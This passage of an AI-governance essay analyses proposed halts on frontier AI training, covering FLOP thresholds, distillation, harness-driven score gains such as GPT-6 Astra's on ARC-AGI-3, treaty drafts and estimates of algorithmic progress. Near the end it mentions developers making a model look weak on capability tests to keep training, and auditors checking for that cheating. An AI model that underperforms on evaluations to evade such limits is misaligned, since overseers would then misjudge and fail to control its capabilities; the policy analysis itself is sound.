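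The limit would have stopped DeepSeek from making R1 the way it did, but it might not have stopped Nvidia from turning an existing model into something about as good. Enforcement would also be difficult near the limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster they would leave unmonitored, need about a week for 10²² FLOP, so 10²³ FLOP would take about ten weeks. If the limit applied to each run separately, a developer could also improve one model in many permitted steps, so a treaty would need a rule for adding up the compute used in each step.

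### Distillation

Nvidia and Microsoft needed so little reinforcement learning partly because they first fine-tuned their models on other models' outputs, a technique called distillation. Nvidia used reasoning written out by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft used reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. A student model only has to imitate the methods that R1 found by trial and error over trillions of tokens. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training a small model on a larger one's detailed explanations produces a gain of about 10 on a range of tests, for about 2.5% of the original training cost.

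Distilling a model requires its answers but not its weights, so anyone who can buy access to a held model can collect training data from it. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, the group that wrote Plan A, gives one reason for the United States to slow its own companies even if China doesn't follow: Chinese companies would then have weaker models to distil from. By the same reasoning, if a halt leaves Astra on sale, other developers can use its answers to bring their models closer to it, unless the post-training limit stops them or OpenAI notices and cuts them off.

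Training a student model on a stronger model's answers is a way of catching up with the frontier, so it belongs to the spread of existing capabilities. The student approaches its teacher's ability, and during a halt the best teacher stays the same. But a model can also teach itself. Its developer lets it work on hard problems for a long time, keeps only the answers that pass a program's check, and trains the model to produce such answers more quickly. The improved model can then attempt harder problems. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* argues that good reasoning examples have become so cheap that the preconditions for this type of recursive self-improvement are in place, although the data don't directly show it happening.

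Each round of this changes the weights, so the post-training limit would apply, but generating the examples might pass as ordinary inference. AI Futures Project considers a pause in which companies may only serve customers, and says one of the biggest pitfalls is that companies could generate training data to use once the pause ends.

### The software around a model

A limit on post-training has no effect on methods that don't change the weights. A model on its own only turns text into more text. To make it do a job, developers surround it with a program, called a harness or scaffold, that passes it the task, runs the tools it calls, keeps a record of the work and controls how much of that record is included in the model's input at each step.

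Improving the harness can raise a model's scores a great deal. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes a method that automatically proposes changes to a harness and keeps one only if it doesn't lower the score on either of two sets of tasks. The open-weight model GLM-5 went from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, a test in which a model operates simulated apps, with the same weights, tools and budget. *Mingbird* (2026) cites an experiment in which Starace ran five models in three harnesses and found that a single model's score differed by up to 28 points between harnesses.

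The improvement depends on the task. *SIA* (2026) reports an experiment that first changed only gpt-oss-120b's harness, then also trained its weights. On LawBench, a test of legal knowledge, the better harness raised the score from 13.5% to 50.0%, and training raised it further to 70.1%. On a task that called for fast code, the better harness did almost nothing, but adding training cut the code's running time from about 12.5 milliseconds to 1.

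GPT-6 Astra is a recent example at the frontier. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal, and people can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the same day in September 2026, Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness. In the Standard harness, Astra carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter also preserves its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it gets long. The higher-scoring run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the other. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none".

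The weights were the same in both tests, so the model already had the ability to win nearly all the games, and anyone who had seen only the first score would have badly underestimated it. This is a problem for a halt, because a government that tests a model with a poor harness and judges it acceptable may discover its mistake only after users have built a better harness.

The Standard harness, though, removed Astra's usual access to its earlier reasoning, and the Provider Adapter restored it, so the 37 points should not be counted as an improvement to a finished model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the company trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, and that ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, already work this way. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare all companies' models under the same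 minimal conditions.

The better software also did not make an old model as good as a new one. When OpenAI turned on the same two features for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra scored higher than that without the features, although on a different set of games. With the Standard harness, Sol had scored only 7.8%. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, The Next Web points out that the widely repeated comparison of this 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% uses scores from different harnesses, and admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake.

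The example therefore gives premise 2 some support. Software made a big difference to both models, but so did using a newer model, and a halt would prevent newer models. The example is only weak evidence, though, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work, and we can't convert the scores into a compute-equivalent gain without knowing how scores on the test grow with training.

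### More inference per question

Another way to improve a model's answers without changing its weights is to use more computing power on each one. The model can reason for longer, or it can make many attempts and submit the best. In one example that Davidson and colleagues surveyed, a verifier rated 100 candidate solutions to each problem and picked the highest-rated one. This improved results on a maths test by as much as a more than 26-fold increase in training compute would have, but each answer took about 200 times as much inference compute.

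Using a hundred times the usual computing for a single 1,000-token answer from a model with 100 billion weights would occupy one H100 for about 40 seconds, which no inspector could notice. Running thousands of AI workers all day with a hundred times the usual inference would require a data centre, which is much easier to find. Extra inference could therefore help a small group with one crucial problem, such as a single software flaw, long before it let them run something like a frontier laboratory.

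Epoch AI compared two versions of Anthropic's Claude and found that longer inference and reasoning training contributed about equally to the gain. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that the training helps mostly by letting models make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his claim that reinforcement learning needs roughly 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more inference. If he is right, that would be good news for advocates of a halt, because inexpensive post-training would soon stop helping and further improvement would be expensive. Epoch replies that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls fast.

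Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan may rely too heavily on AI improvements requiring a great deal of computing, and that reasoning models are an early sign that this is changing. They are especially worried about a future method that makes much better use of inference or fine-tuning, because it could arrive with little warning.

### Existing models as AI researchers

People can also use models to look for the next improvement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work. Anthropic was reporting on itself and used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact figure deserves little trust. But even if the true share is half that, existing models are now doing a good deal of AI research. This is a reason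 to reconsider Scher and colleagues' August 2025 judgement that existing models couldn't obviously advance the creation of superintelligence much through inference alone.

In 2026, David Krueger, an AI researcher who himself wants to stop AI, objected to halts that permit the use of existing models. He argued that approved uses can still drive progress because, even if nobody trains anything, models can help people develop better tools and better ways of combining models with tools. Governments could try to prohibit requests that serve AI research, but a user could split a prohibited request into permitted ones, and hiding this may be easier than detecting it. Krueger concluded that a halt should go further and dismantle the supply chain for AI chips.

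The harness experiments make his objection more credible. An automated process produced the changes to GLM-5's harness. In a separate test, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, and Astra wrote planners, search programs and small software libraries for individual games.

One reply is to restrict the research itself, whether people or models do it. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would restrict research on training methods that greatly raise capability or greatly reduce the FLOP required. But it leaves out methods that don't change a model's weights, so research on better harnesses would apparently stay legal. Extending the treaty to cover that research would mean regulating a large part of ordinary software development.

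AI Futures Project proposes that companies be allowed to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors inside the companies would check what the models were doing. The group designed this rule to slow down companies that keep training new models. It would stop working nine months into a halt, because every existing model would then be old enough. A cap on capability, which the group mentions as a more complicated alternative, would keep working, and so would a ban on using any AI for AI research. Both would still depend on auditors recognising AI research, and neither would restrict people who run published models on their own machines.

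Advocates can also point to diminishing returns. *A Survey of Scaling in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2025) describes work on reinforcement learning, called ScaleRL, in which improvement starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off at a clear ceiling. If harnesses and inference follow the same pattern, a frozen model will improve quickly for a while and then stall. But the survey also covers ProRL, which found that prolonged reinforcement learning can produce qualitatively new reasoning strategies even in fairly small models, so a ceiling measured for one method may not hold for the next.

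Researchers also have to test their ideas, and a halt would make this harder for human and AI researchers alike. A model can propose thousands of new training methods, but finding out which of them work in very large models means training very large models. How much this slows research depends on how many useful methods also work at small scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* examines the possibility that the most important ones only help when used with a lot of computing power. It also gives a counterexample, layer normalisation, which sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still in common use. A method like that could be discovered in a small, legal experiment during a halt, and it would then improve every training run that the law still allowed.

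## Where proposals set the limit on training

Nobody can reliably tell how capable a model will be before training it, so a treaty can't simply forbid models more capable than today's. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit capability, but they limit FLOP because it is fairly easy to define and measure. Other proposals also limit FLOP, but their limits differ by a factor of a thousand, and some would rise over time while others would fall.

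### Counting the FLOP

Written as a formula, the rule of thumb for training is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are, near enough, the weights. The rule is for dense models, which use every weight on every token. Here are two such models, each trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- 70 billion parameters: 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- 10 billion parameters: 6 × (1 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²³ FLOP

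The larger model has the dimensions of Llama 3 70B, which Meta published in April 2024. Nobody could train it again under the MIRI team's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, but training the smaller model would be just under the limit.

Inspectors can check such a figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they ran. Running at half their top speed, 1,000 H100s would need about 146 days to train the larger model and 21 days to train the smaller. If the chips were busy for much longer than that, the developer would have to explain what the extra time was used for.

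A limit on training FLOP is not a limit on the size of the model, because many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design that sends each token through only part of the network. Only the weights a token passes through count toward the total. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion of them per token, so training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using every weight for every token would have taken about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

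How a proposal defines an operation also affects what its limit covers. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision, and an H100 performs about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Scher and colleagues count either the raw number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) defines a FLOP as a 32-bit operation, so a developer who trained in 16 or 8 bits could argue that none of its arithmetic counted.

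Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them. Writing takes about two FLOP per weight per token. If the model writes ten tokens for every one it trains on, the total is 26 FLOP per weight for each training token, more than four times the 6 that the rule gives. The MIRI draft names reinforcement learning as a kind of training run but doesn't specify whether the writing counts. A treaty would have to specify this, because otherwise developers would do as much of the work as possible in whichever part wasn't counted.

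### The proposals from 2023 to 2026

In TIME in March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute's open letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a limit on the computing power that anyone, including governments and militaries, could use to train an AI system. He gave no figure, but he wanted the limit to fall over the years as training algorithms became more efficient. He also wanted to shut down all the large GPU clusters, which would have ended most commercial use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

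Miotti, then at the AI company Conjecture, turned the idea into a proposed treaty later that year. States would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and regulate those above 10²¹, for example by requiring outside audits and risk estimates. They would meet at least once a year to review the limits, which Miotti expected to fall as algorithms improved.

The ban in Miotti's draft covers possession and use as well as development, and its general obligations make no exception for existing models. This would have mattered less in 2023 than it does now. Llama 2 70B, which Meta published that July, took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP and would have stayed legal, but its successor a year later would have been banned. Dozens of existing models are now above 10²⁴ FLOP, and many are on private disks, so enforcing the ban today would require the kind of search that advocates of a halt say is unnecessary.

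Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed a much higher training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). No model known at the time had used that much training compute. He also proposed a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model, which is the top speed of about 100,000 H100s. Aguirre wants to prevent superintelligence and highly autonomous general AI while allowing more powerful tools. His training limit would let developers go somewhat beyond the current frontier, so it isn't strictly a halt.

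In November 2025, Scher and colleagues returned to Miotti's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit was looser by then, because two more years of research had made it possible to train a more capable model with the same compute.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, proposes a limit on AI capability that rises over time. Its scenario, in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast. The blogger Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that the two governments would agree on the limit and, from the early 2030s, raise it together at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop for a while at about the level of the most gifted humans and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make stronger ones safe. The group expects any treaty to collapse eventually,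 as nuclear treaties have, and wants to make progress on safety before it does.

The scenario also describes a long stop, Plan S. In the discussion under AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors says that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A."

Under Plan A, the United States and China would stop letting big companies train new open-weight models after 2030, but nobody would track down existing ones, according to Alexander's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. One reason for the ban is that a developer can't add safeguards to a model that other people run on their own machines. Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom, though perhaps a small one, since few companies may want to give away a model that cost $10 billion to train.

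Developers could not release their model weights but would have to publish their research, to keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, wants openness about "everything but the model weights". Any company with enough chips could then build a comparable model. Alexander sees an obvious risk that a less idealistic government would adopt the ban on open weights without the duty to publish research.

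In August 2026, the same group suggested ways for the United States to slow its own developers without waiting for China. None limits the FLOP of a training run. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers. A milder version would reserve at least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research with published results, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Another would restrict AI research to older models. AI Futures Project prefers a cap on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as estimated by independent assessors. The group admits that this risk is enormous. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

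Five per cent is also a lot for a large company. If it had a million H100-equivalents, five per cent would be 50,000 chips. Running at half speed for 90 days, they would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly 200 times the MIRI team's limit. So all of these options except the pause would slow the frontier without stopping it.

| Proposal | Limit | Direction over time | Existing models |
|---|---|---|---|
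| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | A ceiling on training, with no figure | Down | Closing large clusters would end most services |
| Miotti, 2023 | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation above 10²¹ | Yearly review, probably down | No possession or use above the limit |
| Aguirre, 2025 | 10²⁷ FLOP for training, 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running | Fixed starting figure | All known models were below the training limit |
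| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors' approval above 10²² | Coalition can move it either way | Use continues, with a limit on post-training |
| AI Futures Project, Plan A, July 2026 | A shared ceiling on capability | Up, gradually | No hunt for old open-weight models, no new ones after 2030 |
| AI Futures Project, US-only options, August 2026 | Shares of computing, age of models used for research, or estimated risk | Depends on the option | Companies go on selling them |

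### Who would run the MIRI agreement

The MIRI draft sets out the most detailed procedure of these proposals. Anyone may train a model with less than 10²² FLOP without asking permission. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government must report the run before it starts and hand over the code, the data and an estimate of the FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. They also check that the developer uses only training methods on an approved list. During the run, officials can ask for copies of the partly trained model and can order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities.

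Those officials work for the Coalition Technical Body, a staff of specialists under a Director-General. The body can make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. An Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, sits above the technical body. The council acts by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

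This matters most when the limit has to change. If researchers discover a much more efficient way to train models, the Director-General can lower the limit at once, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. A government whose companies are well placed to exploit the discovery could then restore the old limit by withholding its consent.

Miotti's draft has a similar weakness, since it leaves the level of the limit to yearly conferences and a future agency. Neither text makes the limit fall automatically. A treaty could instead lower it on a fixed schedule unless both powers agreed to stop lowering it, so a deadlock would make the halt stricter rather than weaker. But if algorithms improved more slowly than expected, the treaty would forbid harmless models.

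### Why the limit is below models that already exist

The MIRI limit would stop much more than the training of more capable models, which is all that advocates of a halt say has to stop. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, so the limit is only a quarter or a fifth of the compute used to train models that anyone can already download.

To hold capability where it is, a training limit has to be lower than the compute today's models took, because algorithms improve. Suppose that a certain level of capability takes *F* FLOP today and that better methods later cut the requirement by a factor of *g*. A limit of *F* would then permit a model that would have taken *g* × *F* FLOP with the old methods, which would be more capable than today's. The limit therefore has to be *F*/*g* or less. Scher and colleagues use a historical rate of threefold a year for *g*.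 At that rate, a limit of one-fifth of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120B would keep new models from matching it for about a year and a half.

The *F* in this calculation also isn't the size of the largest run, because R1 and gpt-oss-120B came close to the frontier with about 1% of the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that the largest runs had used by 2025. A limit just under the largest run would therefore let anyone train a model like R1 with about a hundred times the FLOP. The lack of a catastrophe from models trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP doesn't show that smaller runs will be safe, because those models used the methods of the time and the treaty would govern what people do with later ones.

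A limit this low also stops developers who are behind from catching up. A company training its own equivalent of GPT-6 Astra wouldn't be advancing the frontier, but it would almost certainly need far more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The treaty can't make an exception for it, because a run that would match Astra and a run that would surpass it look the same in FLOP. The limit therefore blocks one of the main ways existing capabilities spread, which is other developers building equivalent models themselves, even though advocates say those capabilities may keep spreading.

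This is partly an advantage for safety, since it makes an open-weight equivalent of Astra much less likely. The rule is also less harsh than it sounds, because developers who are behind can use better methods too. Scher and colleagues expect models trained at the limit when a treaty begins to be more capable, potentially much more so, than models of that size in 2025. Someone starting from nothing could probably still make a useful model, but it couldn't compete with the best.

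### Who bears the cost

The companies and countries that are behind when the halt begins would lose the most. A French or Indian developer that had planned to reach the frontier in two years could no longer do so. It would have to rent a model from an American company, use a published one, or settle for a small one of its own. It would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector even to train a new mid-sized model. A government that wants a strong model in its own language, trained on its own data and under its own control, would be in the same position.

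The leading developers would give up their next models and the revenue that was supposed to pay for their data centres, but they would gain protection from new competitors. OpenAI could sell Astra for years knowing that nobody could legally train a rival from scratch. Published models would limit what OpenAI could charge, but only for work they do about as well as Astra.

The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for a limit below the existing maximum, made the United States and other naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. The MIRI draft doesn't make anyone scrap a model. This keeps the burden on users low, but whoever has the best models when the proposed treaty begins gets to keep them, while others are barred from building equally good ones.

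Scher and colleagues acknowledge many of their proposal's drawbacks: the world would forgo useful AI, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the United States would give up its technological lead. They suggest offering other countries security and access to AI infrastructure in return for joining. The offer's appeal depends on who controls the infrastructure, and a country that distrusts both Washington and Beijing may see little value in it.

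Plan A shifts the burden to the leaders, who have to publish their methods. Everyone with enough chips can train up to the same limit, which rises over time. Alexander reports a forecast of about ten companies in three to six countries by 2035, each with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. The plan would be much fairer to latecomers, but it depends on continuing to train stronger models, which supporters of a halt want to prevent.

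### The dispute over FLOP as a measure of danger

These proposals assume that training FLOP are a good enough stand-in for danger. Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that they aren't, because the relationship between computing and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. Smaller models have repeatedly outperformed much larger ones, and training FLOP don't capture the gains from better data or from more computing at inference. Hooker advised governments that still want thresholds to adjust them as the field changes and to combine them with other measures of risk.

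Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend a narrower use in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also from 2024. They agree that FLOP are an imperfect proxy, but point out that developers can estimate them before training, outsiders can verify them, and a high threshold affects only developers with very large budgets. They therefore recommend that governments use FLOP as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not as the only basis for deciding what a developer must do. The EU's AI Act works roughly this way. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue that its model doesn't.

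Later events have mostly supported Hooker on ranking models. A regulator who ranked models by FLOP would have put GPT-5 below GPT-4.5 and missed most of the gain from reasoning training.

A fixed threshold also catches more models as training budgets grow. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. If the threshold is used as a filter, that growth adds a lot of paperwork. Meanwhile, the compute needed to reach a given capability keeps falling, so the threshold becomes too strict for some models and too lenient for others.

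Heim and Koessler's defence of thresholds as filters doesn't extend to a training ban. When a filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to run some tests and fill in some forms, whereas a ban prevents the model from being trained at all. The MIRI draft uses a filter in their sense between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, where inspectors review each run and decide whether to allow it. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans runs without individual review unless they qualify for an exception.

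Still, a halt can work even if FLOP doesn't rank models correctly, as long as nobody can make a dangerous model below the limit. GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with less computing, but this is irrelevant if both were far above the limit. Advocates can accept that the ban will stop thousands of harmless models and argue that a simple rule is worth it. Hooker's objection is serious only where small runs produce surprisingly strong models.

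There are some signs that capable models can be trained within the limit. Microsoft's Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which took around 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit. Its reasoning version achieved impressive scores with very little extra training. Phi-4 isn't generally considered dangerous, and it was trained partly on text generated by larger models. But it was made with 2024 methods, and larger models now generate much better text.

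A proposal could set the limit using direct tests of capability instead of FLOP, as Plan A's ceiling seems to require. A developer could then train freely until its model reached the permitted level. This would let latecomers catch up, and the limit would also cover small but powerful models. However, the test comes after at least part of the training. A test with a poor harness can miss much of what a model can do, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed, and a company that wants to continue training has a reason to make its model look weak. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch a company doing this by training the model briefly on the tested tasks and reviewing the company's research for signs of cheating. If they missed it, a model above the ceiling would already exist.

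Scher and colleagues would supplement the training limit with tests. Their coalition would evaluate models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP to see how capable that amount of training now makes a model. It would lower the limit if the results became alarming, but by then the developer would already have the weights of the model that caused the alarm.

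## How better algorithms weaken a training limit over time

Even early proposals for a training limit included the caveat that better algorithms could weaken it. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a plan to confine advanced AI development to one international body, acknowledged that a compute threshold might become unworkable as advanced models got smaller and cheaper to build. How fast algorithms improve determines how long governments could keep a limit effective by lowering it, and how soon they would have to restrict research as well.

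### The arithmetic of a declining limit

Let g be the factor by which the FLOP needed for a given capability fall each year. To keep the best legal model equally capable, a limit that starts at L₀ has to fall after t years to:

L(t) = L₀ / gᵗ

For a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, three years of progress would require:

- at g = 3: 10²⁴ / 3³ ≈ 4 × 10²² FLOP
- at g = 6: 10²⁴ / 6³ ≈ 5 × 10²¹ FLOP

The lower figure is already under 10²² FLOP, the amount that the MIRI draft lets anyone use without permission.

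Scher and colleagues point out that the smallest chip cluster inspectors must monitor shrinks at the same rate. Their allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would fall to one after log 16 / log g years, which is about 2.5 years at threefold yearly progress and 1.5 years at sixfold. Few people have a $30,000 H100 at home, but more have a top gaming card, which does perhaps a fifth as many operations per second. The allowance would fall to one such card after about 4 years at threefold progress and 2.5 years at sixfold.

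Peter Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* (2026) that limits on compute would probably become unworkable once a single consumer chip was enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. From then on, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues, a group that includes Barnett, don't know whether anybody could do that, and think it would be wrong in any case.

These dates are too early if the first limit is lower than it needs to be, and nobody knows how many FLOP the first catastrophically dangerous model will take. If it would take 10²⁷ with today's methods, a limit fixed at 10²⁴ would make it illegal to train for about six years at threefold annual progress and four at sixfold. Making the first limit ten times lower would add only about two years at threefold progress and a little over one at sixfold. A low starting limit therefore adds some years, but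 not the decades that Scher and colleagues plan for.

### Why estimates of g differ

The threefold figure is the oldest of the main estimates. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard tests of how well a model predicts text. They found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, each year. They looked only at pre-training, and their data ended before reasoning models existed.

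In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for 179 models, and then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training FLOP F like this:

C = k × ln F + b

In the equation C = k × ln F + b, C is a model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes from the same family, since a developer trains these by the same recipe and they differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To hold C constant, k × ln F has to fall by the same amount, so the compute needed falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

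The estimate of k is the weak point because the researchers had enough data for only three model families, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The Llama 2 family gives an annual rate of about 4, while Llama 3.1 gives about 20. The researchers' full range is from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50.

A few weeks later, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gave much higher figures, using a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, its author took the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and drew a line through them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. For 2023 to 2025, the median across levels was 16-fold a year and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Taking other research into account, the author expects about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. The same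 team's draft treaty, published a month earlier, had used 3-fold a year.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the example of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which outperformed the seven-and-a-half-month-older Qwen2.5-72B with about a tenth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall fortyfold in a year. A critic in the comments objected that the method can't be reliable when its results for single capability levels range from 1.2-fold to more than 19,000-fold. Some of the steepest trend lines start with a model that used a lot of compute. For example, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute, though training methods hadn't improved that much in a week. Even so, the critic agreed that threefold a year was too low for this kind of progress.

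Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 newsletter, reviews the published estimates and gives a rough best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two lower figures, a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei and a study of prices that implies about threefold for open models.

| Yearly factor g | Limit after three years, from 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 16 unmonitored chips to become one | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP does what 10²⁷ does today |
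|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 × 10²² | 2.5 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 10 | 1 × 10²¹ | 1.2 years | 3.0 years |
| 20 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 11 months | 2.3 years |
| 60 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 8 months | 1.7 years |

The estimates differ partly because the higher ones include at least some post-training, which has improved quickly since 2024. They also depend on the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an older study of image recognition, explains that early models can reach an easy target score with a bit more compute, so better algorithms seem to contribute little. If the target is so hard that early models couldn't reach it with any realistic amount of compute, algorithms seem to account for nearly all of the improvement. Developers also train newer models with popular benchmarks in mind, which makes progress look faster than it is.

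Negotiators have to choose a value of g, and any error compounds each year. If they lowered the limit threefold a year while the true rate was 20-fold, the limit would be nearly 300 times too high after three years. With the opposite mistake, it would be nearly 300 times too low and would forbid a great deal of harmless work. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced the compute requirement 7.2-fold on its own. That equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate, so a limit lowered once a year would have been far too high until it caught up.

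### Which kind of progress a halt has to offset

MIRI's figure is also higher because it measures *catch-up* progress, the fall in the compute needed to match an existing model's capabilities. *Frontier* progress is the gain in the most capable models that better methods produce for a given amount of compute. Frontier progress helps predict when AI will reach a new level, and catch-up progress helps predict how soon a small company could match last year's best model.

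A training limit has to offset something like catch-up progress, because it works only as long as nobody can use the permitted FLOP to match the best existing models and then surpass them. But measured catch-up rates probably overstate how fast the compute needed to surpass those models falls, because much of the saving comes from distilling stronger models. Epoch AI points out that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reduce the compute needed to copy its results, but it won't help another run of 10²⁵ FLOP go further. During a halt, the compute needed to match GPT-6 Astra might therefore fall 20-fold a year while the compute needed to surpass it fell much more slowly.

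The right value of g depends on the treaty's purpose. A g between 3 and 10 may be enough to stop the frontier from advancing, but negotiators would need a higher one to stop others from building their own Astra. This distinction helps advocates of a halt, who say they can accept the spread of existing capabilities, though it would help them less if models became good at generating training data for their successors. Even with a g of 3, the limit would fall to a thousandth of its starting value in a little over six years.

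### Restrictions on research

Governments could slow algorithmic progress (lower g) instead of continuing to lower the limit, which may eventually lead to inspections of home computers. Barnett thinks they would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea", but think a lasting halt needs them.

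Article VIII of their draft covers four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training outside monitored facilities, for example over many scattered sites, or for getting round the FLOP limit
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

According to their commentary, the ban would also need to cover better algorithms for inference, although the article's list mentions only training. A division of the treaty's technical staff would classify each line of research as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue under government monitoring. Governments would have to prohibit banned research and could not fund, publish, teach or host it. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for specific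 tasks, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

Article IX is about checking compliance. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, told them which research was banned, punished violations, and gave people a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to work on restricted topics, track where they were employed, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. An unfamiliar technique in an approved training run would be evidence that somebody had done banned research.

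The number of people affected would depend on whom the agency chose to cover. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, a few hundred of whom are critical to frontier development. They expect only thousands or tens of thousands of people to have the skills to contribute to the restricted research, though tens of millions may know the basics. The main AI conferences have about 70,000 attendees. Interviewing 5,000 people a year is a modest task for two large governments, but interviewing 70,000 would take a substantial bureaucracy. Neither group includes talented students who are still unknown in the field.

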